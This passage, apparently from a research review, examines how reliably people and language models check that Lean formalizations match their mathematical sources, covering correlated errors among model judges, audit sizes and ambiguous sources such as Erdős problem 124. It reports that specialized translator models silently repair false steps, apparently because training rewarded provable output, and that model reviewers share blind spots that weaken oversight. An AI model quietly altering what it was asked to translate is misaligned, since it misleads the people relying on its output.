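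M2F's clean result is still surprising. The experts in *FormalMATH* rejected more than a quarter of the machine-written statements that had passed every filter, and the *Annals* specialists made mistakes in 22% of the statements they wrote themselves. M2F's statements may have been better, since much of the material is standard analysis, but M2F's experts may also have missed some errors. A reader can't tell which, because M2F kept no separate record of each verdict and doesn't report testing its experts on statements with known errors. Its checklist covers how each theorem's hypotheses and conclusion compare with the source, but it doesn't mention reading the definitions that the theorem uses.

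### Counts of corrections

Some projects publish how many mistakes they have fixed, but these counts are hard to turn into error rates. According to Browning and colleagues, the *Formal Conjectures* collection held 3,604 formalized statements on 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, a ratio of 14%. The collection's own paper, cited near the start, gives 291 fixes and 7,559 problem statements, or about 4%. The two sources must be counting different things.

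Even consistent counts would not give an error rate, because fixes don't match statements one to one. The count also leaves out errors that nobody has found, and people find more errors in the problems they work on most. It doesn't separate errors found by people from errors found by models, so it can't be used to compare the two. It does show that many errors got past the human reviewers who approve submissions.

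ProofNet, a 2023 benchmark of undergraduate theorems, paired each theorem with a Lean statement to serve as the correct answer. Poiroux and colleagues later published a corrected version, ProofNet#. They also published ProofNetVerif, a set of 3,752 pairs of informal and formal statements that people had labeled as matching or not. These datasets don't measure how well anyone reviews statements in 2026, but studies that use benchmark labels as the truth inherit any mistakes in the labels.

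### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies tested human experts and a current model on the same set of hidden errors, with answers that came from neither. *ProofLoom* (2026), a system for formalizing research on stochastic optimization, comes closer in its evaluation. A human expert and GPT-5.6 Sol independently rate the same Lean output from 1 to 7. If they agree, the rating stands; otherwise, a second expert reads both assessments and decides. Counting how often the second expert sided with each reviewer would give a rough comparison, but it would miss every error that both reviewers overlooked. The second expert also sees both reviewers' reasons, so the decision isn't independent of either.

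A fair comparison would also need many more errors than these studies had. If people missed 14% of unfaithful statements and a model missed 7%, and their mistakes were independent, a study would need about 300 unfaithful statements to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The *Annals* audit found 11 errors, and the Aristotle sample contained 6 unfaithful statements that compiled.

The errors should also be real. Researchers can plant errors in correct statements, as *FaithformBench* does, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those translators make. Lean can settle some cases independently of any reviewer's opinion by disproving the statement. This happened with one problem in FATE-H, a benchmark that M2F also attempted. The problem's Lean statement was faulty and couldn't be proved. GPT-5.2 Pro and other leading models had not flagged the fault, which the team found only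 when investigating the failed proof. But Lean can't disprove a statement that is true and too weak, such as the Goldbach statement with the misplaced arrow.

The 511 fixes in *Formal Conjectures* may be the best available material for comparing machine and human reviewers. Researchers could mix the pre-fix statements with sound ones and give the set to models and to experts who had never seen them. Each fix would show what was wrong with the original statement. The comparison would still be somewhat unfair to people, because these errors had all got past a human reviewer. It could also favor the models, since the repository is public and they may have seen the corrected statements in training. Researchers could reduce that problem by using only fixes merged after a model's training data ends.

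## Whether machine reviewers make the same mistakes

Projects that use machine reviewers usually run more than one and reject a statement if any of them flags it. Browning and colleagues, for example, used models from two companies to audit the *Annals* statements. A second reviewer helps only if it catches errors the first one missed.

A second machine reviewer helps much less if it tends to miss the same statements as the first. Suppose machines write 500 unfaithful statements and each of two machine reviewers misses 10% of them, or 50. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the second will miss about 5 of the 50 that the first missed. If they tend to miss the same statements, the second might miss 30 of those 50. Each reviewer's miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a project that tests them separately can't tell whether to expect 5 or 30 unfaithful statements to get past both.

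Running a second reviewer on statements the first has already accepted would show whether the two make the same mistakes. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) proves that, in general, if an added check misses a given share of the unfaithful statements that got past the earlier checks, at least that share of them survives.

Some systems are designed as if their reviewers' mistakes were independent. *AIProver* (2026), a system for formalizing research mathematics, requires each candidate theorem to survive "four independent verdicts". Two models each give two verdicts, one by comparing the Lean with a version in Mizar, another proof assistant, and one by translating the Lean back into English and comparing that with the original theorem. Two verdicts from the same model are unlikely to be independent. If each verdict independently missed 10% of unfaithful statements,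 1 in 10,000 would pass all four, so probably none of the 500 in the example. If the first verdict missed 10% but each later one missed 60% of those that remained, about 11 would pass.

### How often language models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, against 33% for random guessing, and 42% of the time on the second, against 13%.

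Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about 2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by more than 5. To avoid shared blind spots, Meek and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to translate Lean back into English and an OpenAI model to judge the result. The figures from Kim and colleagues suggest that this precaution helps only a little if both models are good.

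Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The 60% in the example is instead how often the second reviewer is wrong when the first one is. The first measure would always be 100% for reviewers that can only accept or reject, because they have just one wrong answer available.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much models agree beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. The correction matters because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Across 130 models, this excess agreement rose with capability, even between models from different developers.

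Goel and colleagues also found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that accuracy explained only part of this. In statement review the translator is usually a model too, so a reviewer that resembles it may accept its misreadings. Two such reviewers could pass the same bad statement for the same reason.

Newer studies measure the overlap between judges directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli summarized the result as an effective number of independent judges,

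$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, though, and scored the models against the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

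*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested stronger judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. If two reviewers have the same miss rate $p$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the second misses a share $p+\rho(1-p)$ of what the first missed. With $p=0.1$ and $\rho=0.56$, that share is about 60%, as assumed in the example.

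This may overstate how much strong judges have in common, because reference labels contain mistakes. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 5% of items, independently of each other, and 3% of the labels are wrong. When a label is wrong, both judges will usually disagree with it, which counts as a shared error. Their measured accuracy would be about 92%, and their measured error correlation would be about 0.33 instead of zero. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping labels hardly changed the correlation among ten open-weight judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the items, so a few bad labels would affect their measured correlation much less.

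They also found that frontier and open-weight judges shared few errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Combining the two kinds could therefore make the reviews more independent, but the open-weight judges were wrong about a third of the time. In the example, a second reviewer like them would miss about 22 of the 50 (44%) and reject roughly 3,000 faithful statements that the first reviewer had accepted.

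### Shared misses on formal statements

None of those studies used Lean, and Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their figures to very different tasks. *Beyond Compilation* has the most useful data on formal statements. Across the systems the paper covers, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all but 17 of them. The paper notes that such agreement isn't independent confirmation.

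In the team's audit, a human expert found 3 unfaithful translations among 70 that both judges had accepted. If the same share held for all 1,309 that both accepted, about 56 unfaithful ones got past both judges. Gemini caught at most 17 that GPT-5.2 had missed, so it missed about 56 of at most 73, or at least 77%. This is only a rough guide, because sampling error in the audit could put that minimum anywhere from about 54% to 90%, and the 70 translations all came from one system. But it is in line with the pessimistic version of the example.

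Gemini added little partly because it was the more lenient judge for every system, so its small contribution doesn't show that it shared GPT-5.2's blind spots. Still, GPT-5.2 alone would have let through nearly the same translations as the pair. *FormalMATH* provides similar evidence, since its experts rejected many statements that several models had unanimously approved.

Checks that don't rely on a model's reading should be more independent. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that searches for a counterexample to a statement. It also replaces the conclusion with "false" and tries to prove the result, which is possible only if the hypotheses contradict each other. They ran these checks and a model judge on 1,527 labeled statements. The mechanical checks found that 47 statements were false or had contradictory hypotheses, and the judge had already flagged 40 of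 those. The labels agreed with the mechanical checks on five of the other seven.

A counterexample doesn't depend on how a model reads English, so it avoids the shared failures that *M2F* warns about. But it adds little here because it applies to few statements. It never applies to those that are true but too weak, where two model judges would most need help.

### The queue that people have to read

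Machine reviewers also reject some faithful statements, and people have to sort the rejections. Suppose the first reviewer in the example wrongly rejects 5% of faithful statements. It rejects 450 of the 500 unfaithful statements and 475 of the 9,500 faithful ones, so people have to check 925 statements, more than half of them faithful. At five minutes each, that takes about 77 hours.

For $N$ statements, of which a share $e$ is unfaithful, a reviewer with miss rate $m$ and false alarm rate $f$ produces a queue of

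$$N\,\bigl[e(1-m)+(1-e)f\bigr].$$

In the example the bracket is 9.25%, and it doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. People would have to read 9,250 of a hundred thousand statements, or 92,500 of a million, which would take about 7,700 hours. A better translator would lower the percentage, but even if it never made a mistake, people would still receive 5% of everything it wrote. Machine review therefore cuts human reading by a constant factor, about eleven here, while the number of statements may grow by much more.

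A second reviewer lengthens the queue. The table assumes that this reviewer also has a 5% false alarm rate and that its false alarms are independent of the first reviewer's.

| Reviewers | Unfaithful statements accepted | Statements sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 925 |
| Two, with independent misses | 5 | about 1,421 |
| Two, where the second misses 60% of what the first missed | 30 | about 1,396 |

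Adding a second reviewer means people read about 500 more statements to remove 45 errors if the two reviewers' misses are independent, and about 470 more to remove 20 if the misses are shared. Shared false alarms would reduce the extra reading, because the second reviewer would object mostly to statements already in the queue. The assumed 5% false alarm rate is also generous, since Mei and Douglas's full method had rates of 15% to 45%.

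Many systems avoid the queue by having a model redraft whatever a reviewer rejects. If the reviewer wrongly rejects a faithful statement, the model can replace it with an unfaithful one without anybody reading either. Xu and colleagues give an upper bound on this risk. In the example, the second reviewer wrongly rejects about 451 faithful statements that the first had accepted. If the model replaced every one of them with an unfaithful draft that passed, the number of unfaithful statements would rise from 50 to about 500. Real systems should do far better than this.

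An approved statement may need another review if somebody edits a definition it uses, because its meaning may change even though its text stays the same and its proof still compiles. Che and colleagues built a tool that stores a fingerprint of each approved statement and the definitions it depends on, and flags the statement for a new review only if one of these changes. In a test on 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib versions with 12,898 simulated approvals, it flagged 118. Methods that compared the source text either missed at least 38 of those or flagged at least 13 times as many.

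### Random audits

The queue contains only statements that the machines rejected, so people could review all of it without error and never see the 50, 30 or 5 unfaithful statements that the machines accepted. To estimate how many there are, people also have to read some of the accepted statements, but a random sample is enough.

If auditors check 299 accepted statements chosen at random and find them all faithful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted statements are unfaithful. If the rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 299 faithful statements in a row would be $0.99^{299}$, just under 5%. As with the labeling that tests a machine reviewer, the reading needed hardly grows with output, so the same 299 statements, about 25 hours of reading, would do for 10,000 statements or a million.

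The sample size needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate, so showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 statements are unfaithful takes a sample of about 30,000 with no unfaithful ones, or 2,500 hours of reading. A small audit also doesn't show whether two reviewers miss the same errors. In the example, a sample of 299 accepted statements would contain no unfaithful ones 84% of the time if 5 remained among all those accepted, and 35% of the time if 30 did.

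Reviewers have audited translations that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had both accepted, but each sample was smaller than 299 and contained errors. *Beyond Compilation* reports 2 unfaithful translations in 46 for another system, in addition to the 3 in 70. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), an expert reread 138 such translations and scored 3 substantially lower than the models had. These results suggest that a few percent of the translations two model judges accept are wrong. Auditors who find three errors must have read about 775 statements to claim a rate below 1%.

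The auditors also make mistakes. If they overlook a quarter of the unfaithful statements they read, finding none in a sample of 299 supports a rate below about 1.3% instead of 1%. A project can make this small correction only if it knows how often its auditors miss errors, which it can measure by mixing in statements it already knows to be unfaithful. The auditors shouldn't see the machine's verdict, because people who know a model has approved a statement may read it less carefully.

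### When an average error rate is enough

An audit estimates the average error rate, which is enough for some purposes. If a company trains a prover on a million statements, nobody relies on any particular one, so the company can set a tolerable error rate and use an audit to check whether the statements meet it.

Even here, the sample has to come from the statements that the prover learns from. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol translated competition problems into Lean and a small model, Gobble-Prover-4B, tried to prove them. On MATH-500, a set of mostly easier problems, the paper's own detection method flagged 9.6% of the *proved* statements as unfaithful. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a hard US high-school contest, it flagged 75% and 87.5%. AIME has only 30 problems a year and the prover solved few of them, so the exact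 percentages mean little. But a higher rate on harder problems makes sense, because a faithful version of a hard problem is usually beyond a small prover, while a mistranslated version may be easy.

The same selection is much more worrying for famous open problems. Suppose a system translates 10,000 of them and 1% of its statements are unfaithful. Suppose it can prove 1 in 1,000 of the faithful statements, because they are hard, and half of the unfaithful ones, because the mistakes made them easy. The announced results would then include about 10 proofs of the real problems and 50 proofs of something else. A large random audit of the 10,000 translations would find an error rate of about 1%, even though about five in six of the announced results prove the wrong statement.

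These numbers are also assumptions, and a stronger prover would improve the ratio. But more checks may not solve the problem, because every statement the system announces has passed all of them, so any remaining errors are ones that all the checks missed. A project that announces proofs should therefore audit the statements it has proved rather than all the statements it has translated. Sampling saves no work for a single headline theorem, but someone who knows the subject and Lean can read that one statement and its definitions.

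## Whether a source text settles what the formal statement should say

The audits described above need people who can say which statements are faithful, and qualified people often disagree. Sometimes this is because one of them has made a mistake, but when the source allows more than one reading, reading it more carefully won't produce agreement.

Consider the sentence "The product of two natural numbers is at least as large as each of them." Some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others start at 1, so there are two reasonable ways to write the sentence in Lean:

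```
with zero:     ∀ m n : ℕ, m ≤ m * n ∧ n ≤ m * n
without zero:  ∀ m n : ℕ, 0 < m → 0 < n → m ≤ m * n ∧ n ≤ m * n
```

The upper version is false because 5 · 0 = 0, which is less than 5, while the lower version is true. Two reviewers could both read the Lean correctly and still disagree about which version to reject. One who counts 0 as a natural number would reject the lower version for adding two conditions, and one who starts at 1 would reject the upper version for dropping them.

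If a sentence comes from a textbook that starts the natural numbers at 1, the formal statement can use whichever version is true, since authors rarely mean to claim something false. But if a student wrote the sentence in a course that counts 0 as a natural number, the student made a mistake, and the true version hides it.

### Fifty-six statements under a stricter rule

The relabeling in *Fyan* gives some idea of how often reviewers make mistakes and how often they apply different standards. The team took 300 pairs from ConsistencyCheck, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate problems. Experts had labeled half consistent and half inconsistent. Claude Opus 5.5 relabeled all 300 without seeing the experts' labels, and the team confirmed every decision. The relabeling used the strict rule described earlier, which allows only conversions that a reader sees at a glance.

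Of the 150 statements that experts had called consistent, 94 passed. The other 56 failed for different reasons:

- 36 were equivalent to the text, but only by an argument;
- 12 depended on a reading or an assumption that the text doesn't state;
- 8 were not equivalent to the text.

Only the last 8 are clear mistakes by the experts. In one of them, the exercise assumes that two permutations move no element in common and that their product is the identity. The Lean version replaces the first assumption with the condition that exactly one of the two permutations moves each element. This is impossible when their product is the identity, so the theorem is vacuous.

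Most of the 36 reflect a disagreement about standards. In some, the Lean version lets a variable take more values than the text does, but another hypothesis rules out the extra ones. An expert who requires only that the two statements be equivalent will accept this, but one who expects the Lean version to follow the text literally will not.

The 12 are the hardest to judge. One exercise states that, on a complex inner-product space, the self-adjoint operators are exactly the normal ones with only real eigenvalues. The Lean version adds that the space is finite-dimensional, which the textbook assumes throughout but the exercise doesn't mention. Without that assumption the statement is false. On the square-integrable functions on [0, 1], the operator that multiplies f(x) by ix is normal and has no eigenvalues, so it meets the condition trivially, but it isn't self-adjoint.

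Under the stricter rule, the Lean version fails because it adds a condition that isn't in the text, but the theorem would be false without that condition. *Fyan* defends this result, arguing that nobody should assume a condition the text doesn't state, however standard it is. That makes the rule easy to apply uniformly, but it treats one sentence as the whole source, and a mathematician with the textbook open would reject a version without the condition.

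### Grades instead of yes or no

*Fyan*'s audit applies the stricter rule in small steps. A model matches each object, hypothesis and conclusion in the text with its counterpart in Lean and records how they differ. A program then grades each match:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The same content and structure |
| 2 | Immediately equivalent once the reader knows the notation or definitions |
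| 1 | A real change, with an argument that the source claim still follows |
| 0 | A mismatch, an omission or a comparison that the audit can't support |

The whole statement gets the lowest grade of any of its parts. Grades 2 and 3 pass, and a statement with grade 1 goes back for redrafting. A project can choose to accept grade 1, but it must then prove in Lean that the changed statement implies a second statement that stays closer to the source. The audit also has to check that second statement, which still takes judgment but is easier to compare with the text.

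Of the 51 statements with grade 1, experts had called 18 consistent and 33 inconsistent. In these cases, a yes-or-no label depends on a choice of standard that a grade shows and the label does not.

The comparison method was a single question to the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its instructions amounted to the stricter rule: the objects, hypotheses and conclusion had to be the same, with nothing added or left out. It nevertheless accepted 48 of the 56 relabeled statements, while the audit rejected 29 of them. The relabeling also changed the overall results:

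| Labels taken as the truth | Miss rate, audit | Miss rate, single question | False alarm rate, audit | False alarm rate, single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original expert labels | 12.7% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 5.3% |
| Labels under the stricter rule | 22.3% | 36.4% | 10.6% | 0% |

Under the original labels, the single question was right on 88% of statements and the audit on 81%. Under the stricter labels, the audit was right on 81% and the single question on 75%. The audit's lead should be discounted somewhat, because the same team designed the audit, chose the rule and confirmed the labels. But the reversal shows that which reviewer is more accurate depends on what counts as faithful.

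The single question's poor result also shows that a reviewer given a rule may not follow it. The audit did better by comparing the parts separately against a fixed list of allowed conversions. Most of its remaining errors involved that list. It gave grade 2 to all 46 unfaithful statements it missed, because the model had recorded a real difference as an allowed conversion.

The model also made the opposite error. One exercise concerns the intersection of two subgroups, which Mathlib writes as an infimum, `H ⊓ K`. Mathlib users immediately read this as "intersection", but the model recorded it as an equivalence that needed an argument, and the statement failed. The *Fyan* team excludes such equivalences because nobody can say how long an acceptable argument may be. "At a glance" has a similar problem, since readers differ in what they see at a glance.

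### How often the context settles the reading

In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) also give reviewers the definitions and conventions that each item needs from its source. For their benchmark, FaithAlign, four annotators with graduate-level training linked phrases in the source to the matching parts of the Lean statement and labeled each link faithful or unfaithful. The benchmark has 460 items and 4,982 links. Where the source still left a choice open, the annotators wrote down an assumption that settled it, so no item in this main set is undecidable.

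The annotators used the "undecidable" label only in a companion set of 146 items, from which the team removed the surrounding text and the added assumptions. The annotators judged 85 of these items undecidable (58%), along with 424 of 1,481 links. These figures don't show how often mathematical writing is ambiguous, because the team chose items that would become undecidable once this context was removed.

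A better clue is that, even with the context in front of them, the annotators added no assumptions to at least half of the items in each of the benchmark's four groups of sources. The median length of the added assumptions is zero characters in every group. For the items with no added assumptions, the annotators thought that the source settled the reading. They may have overlooked some ambiguities, but this suggests that much of the disagreement about isolated sentences would disappear if reviewers had the source.

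One exercise in a linear algebra textbook concerns a vector space over F, which the book defines early on as either the real or the complex numbers. The Lean version in ProofNet covers only the complex numbers. The experts who released ProofNet accepted this version, but the experts who later corrected the benchmark rejected it, and the book's definition of F shows they were right to do so.

A word can also have one clear meaning in the source and a different one in Lean. A textbook exercise asks for a proof that any ideal of the ring of 2 × 2 real matrices is either zero or the whole ring. The textbook means a two-sided ideal, which is closed under multiplication by any matrix on either side. Mathlib's `Ideal` requires closure only under multiplication on the left. The matrices whose second column is zero form such an ideal, so the Lean version is false. *Fyan*'s audit had found Mathlib's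 definition but mistakenly accepted the statement, because its procedure did not require comparing the two meanings.

Finding the context can take much more reading than the statement itself does. In the largest group of FaithAlign items, which comes from a logic textbook, the median statement is 392 characters long and the median context is 13,850.

### Choices that matter and choices that don't

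Two items from the companion set show that some undecidable readings are more serious than others. The first is Euclid's theorem that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. Some people count equilateral triangles as isosceles, but Euclid's definition excludes them. The Lean version assumes only that two sides are equal, so it includes equilateral triangles. Feng and colleagues label it faithful under one convention and unfaithful under the other. But a proof of the Lean version establishes the theorem under both, so someone who wants to know whether Euclid's theorem is true doesn't need to choose between them.

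The second item says that if N is a strictly upper triangular n × n matrix, then Nⁿ = 0. The item doesn't say what kind of entries the matrix has, and the Lean version assumes they are real numbers. The textbook the item comes from allows entries from any commutative ring, so a proof of the Lean version would leave most of the textbook's claim unproved.

This suggests that some disputes can be avoided by formalizing a version that implies every reasonable reading, if one exists. This works for the triangles, and for the matrices if the Lean version allows any commutative ring. It doesn't work for the product of two natural numbers, because the reading that includes 0 is stronger but false.

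Someone has to notice the ambiguity before they can do this, and current models are bad at noticing it. Feng and colleagues paired each of the 85 undecidable items with two versions that had full context. One was the original item, and the other had context or assumptions they wrote to reverse the verdict, so the Lean statement was faithful in one and unfaithful in the other. GPT-6 Astra judged both versions correctly for 96.9% of the items. Without the context, it called only 28.2% of the items undecidable, although the instructions offered that label. Claude Opus 5 called 2.4% undecidable.

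For 52 of the 85 items, Astra got both full-context versions right in all three attempts, yet gave a definite verdict every time the context was missing. It could judge either reading when it was stated, but usually assumed one when neither was. A project that relies on machine reviewers therefore shouldn't treat a confident verdict as evidence that the source is clear.

### When the source is wrong

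A source text can also be clear but false. The formalizer then has to decide whether to reproduce the error or correct it, and an AI translator may do either without flagging it.

*FaithformBench* tests whether translation into Lean preserves errors, using 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions. A language model alters each step slightly so that it no longer follows. A system then translates both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tries to prove or disprove each translation. If the prover proves the translation of an altered step, the translator has lost the error, which the paper calls "silent correction".

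In one case, the correct step starts from 3ˣ = 5 and contains the number 45, which the team's program changed to 51. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean, treated x as a real number in the correct version but as a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the hypothesis is impossible and the false claim becomes provable. The error is still there, but the test can't distinguish such cases from real repairs.

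All four small models trained to translate mathematics into Lean often turned altered steps into provable statements. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did so most often on the three harder sets of problems. The four general-purpose models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so much less often. The most likely explanation is that training rewarded the specialized models for statements that a prover could prove, and a repaired statement is easier to prove than a faithful translation of a mistake.

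A second test supports this. When a simple program rather than a language model altered the steps, the share of Goedel's translations of those steps that could be proved rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problems. The team thinks the program's cruder errors were easier for Goedel to detect and correct. The benchmark's rates are lower bounds because it misses any error that the prover can't settle either way.

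Whether to repair an error in a source depends on what the formalization is for. Someone using Lean to check a student's or a model's reasoning needs the translation to preserve errors so that the check can find them. Someone building a library has good reason to repair a false exercise, as Lee and colleagues did when they added n ≥ 2, because nobody can prove the false version. But the formalizer should record the repair. Otherwise, readers will conclude that the printed statement is true, and they won't know to check whether the formalizer guessed correctly about what was missing.

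### Erdős problem 124

In late 2025, a Lean proof answered a question exactly as its source had stated it, and people then doubted whether that was the intended question. It was number 124 on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which collects the hundreds of open problems Paul Erdős left. The problem starts with a set of different whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) for each base d add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

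The answer depends on whether the exponent 0 is allowed. If it is, each base contributes a 1, and the problem is easy. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the powers in increasing order are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Brown's criterion implies that every positive integer is a sum of terms from such a list if the list starts with 1 and each later term is at most one more than the sum of the terms before it.

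To check the condition, let N be the next term. For each base d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the last one before some power D that is at least N. They add up to

$$\frac{D-1}{d-1}\ \ge\ \frac{N-1}{d-1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least N − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So N is at most one more than the sum of the earlier terms, and Brown's criterion applies.

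If the exponents must be at least 1, the list no longer starts with 1 and this argument fails. The bases also need to have no common factor, since otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it. *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996) posed this harder version.

Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the AI company Harmonic, gave the problem to its system Aristotle, which found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours. On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) asked in the Lean forum thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was right. About two and a half hours later, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. He added that it was the easier of two versions, and that the proof appeared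 to have no bearing on the harder one.

Alexeev had been similarly careful in a comment quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, where he said he believed the Lean statement was faithful to a strengthening of the conjecture on Bloom's site. The strengthening is probably that the result covers every natural number, not only sufficiently large ones. The theorem in a separate Lean project, cameronfreer's *Erdős Problem 124 (Solved Variant)*, has that form, and the project's description warns that the theorem isn't the open 1996 conjecture.

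It is less certain what Erdős intended, and he died in 1996, so he can't be asked. According to Bloom, the easier version appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997, with Erdős as their only author. Mindplex also quotes Tao as saying that Erdős omitted a key hypothesis. Bloom suggests that Erdős may have known the easy answer and miswritten the problem, but he calls this "pure speculation". He also points out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

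The Lean statement matches the 1997 question but not the 1996 conjecture, so whether a reviewer would have been right to accept it depends on which text they compared it with. Both texts are clear enough, but people disagree about which one "problem 124" refers to.

The episode is also a reason to reproduce a source before repairing it. If Alexeev had quietly added the missing condition, Aristotle would have worked on the harder problem, and people might not have learned that the printed question was easy. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in the *Formal Conjectures* collection, now states both versions as separate theorems. It credits Alexeev and Aristotle with solving the one that allows exponent 0. The other is for exponents that start above 0.

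### Rules, authors and conventions

A clear written rule could remove much of the disagreement among reviewers. In *Fyan*'s sample, 36 of the 56 disputed labels depend on whether a formal statement counts as faithful when it takes an argument to show that it is equivalent to the source. Another 12 depend on whether the reviewer may use assumptions that aren't in the source sentence. A project can answer both questions in advance. The first answer can differ between projects, since differences that would confuse readers of a library can be acceptable in a prover's training data. For the second, it makes sense to count the whole book or paper as the source.

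The evidence that this would work is indirect, because *Fyan* doesn't test whether people who apply the rule independently agree. The reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* shared a grading scale and still disagreed often, and *Fyan*'s single question shows that a model can have the rule and not follow it. A rule should at least let people identify which disagreements are mistakes.

No rule of this kind can supply what the source leaves out. If the author is alive, the simplest course is to ask them, as the team that formalized theorems from the *Annals* did when a paper seemed to lack a hypothesis. The author has the same authority over the statement as a person has over their own question, though the author may decide the answer only when asked.

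If nobody can ask the author, people need a convention for interpreting the text. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each for his site. His versions don't prove what Erdős meant, but they give everyone the same text to compare a formal statement with. For the sentence about products, the convention could be a comment above the Lean code saying the natural numbers start at 1.

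## Whether new definitions make the reading grow

A one-line statement is quick to review if the reader already trusts every term in it. This is true of the Riemann hypothesis, whose definition people had reviewed before anyone claimed a proof. But many new theorems concern objects that Mathlib doesn't define, so whoever writes such a theorem also writes the definitions, and the reader has to check those too.

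### One line and 23 definitions

One of the manuscripts in OpenAI's collection of machine-generated mathematics claims that a certain finite shape exists. The shape is two-dimensional and made of triangles glued together. Any loop in it that can shrink to a point can be filled in with a number of triangles proportional to the loop's length. Yet the group formed by its loops can't act in a well-behaved way on any CAT(0) space, which is a space whose triangles are at least as thin as flat ones. In Lean, the whole theorem is one line:

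```
theorem main : MainStatement.{u}
```

The line contains none of this mathematics, which sits in `MainStatement` and the definitions beneath it. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, describe a tool that collects these definitions automatically. The project behind this theorem has 4,550 declarations, and the tool kept 24 of them, counting the theorem itself. The rest matter only to the proof. The 24 take up about 90 lines:

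| Part of the claim | Declarations to read |
|---|---|
| The theorem and `MainStatement` | 2 |
| The shape and its points | 4 |
| The shape has no higher-dimensional holes | 1 |
| Loops can be filled in with few triangles | 7 |
| The group has no well-behaved action on a CAT(0) space | 4 |
| The group is hyperbolic | 3 |
| No equivalent shape has a metric of a stricter kind, CAT(−1) | 3 |

The longest chain runs from `main` through `MainStatement`, `LinearDiskFilling`, `Disk`, `DiskHomotopy`, `DiskMove`, `Edge`, `Vertex` and `FiniteComplex` before it reaches Mathlib. A reviewer can't always judge each definition in such a chain on its own. For example, `WordLength` measures how many generators it takes to write an element of a group. It takes the smallest number in a set, and Mathlib defines the smallest number in an empty set as 0. An element that the generators can't produce therefore gets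 length 0, as if it were the identity. This looks like a mistake until the reader reaches `WordHyperbolic`, which requires the generators to produce the whole group.

The real discrepancy is that the manuscript's shape is two-dimensional, but the Lean statement doesn't require this. `FiniteComplex` records how many corners the shape has and which sets of corners form its faces, and a face can have any number of corners. A higher-dimensional shape would satisfy the Lean theorem, so the theorem is weaker than the manuscript's claim.

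Omissions are hard to find. A reviewer who finds a wrong definition can stop there, but a missing condition could belong in any of the definitions, so the reviewer has to read all of them to be sure it is absent. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the whole project, reported that the Lean matched the claim, but the Lean version leaves out the dimension, as OpenAI disclosed in its notes on the project. Such notes save a reader a lot of work if they are complete, but checking that requires reading the definitions.

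This theorem is fairly typical. Shen and colleagues ran their tool on 201 main results from the collection and found that the median result depends on 17 project declarations. The middle half depend on between 7 and 38, and the largest number is 1,041. Altogether, the 201 results depend on about 5,300 definitions and similar declarations. At five minutes each, reading those would take about 440 hours, compared with 17 hours for the 201 theorem statements. That is an overestimate, because some declarations are trivial abbreviations and some are shared by several results, but definitions would clearly take up most of the reading time.

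### Checking a definition once

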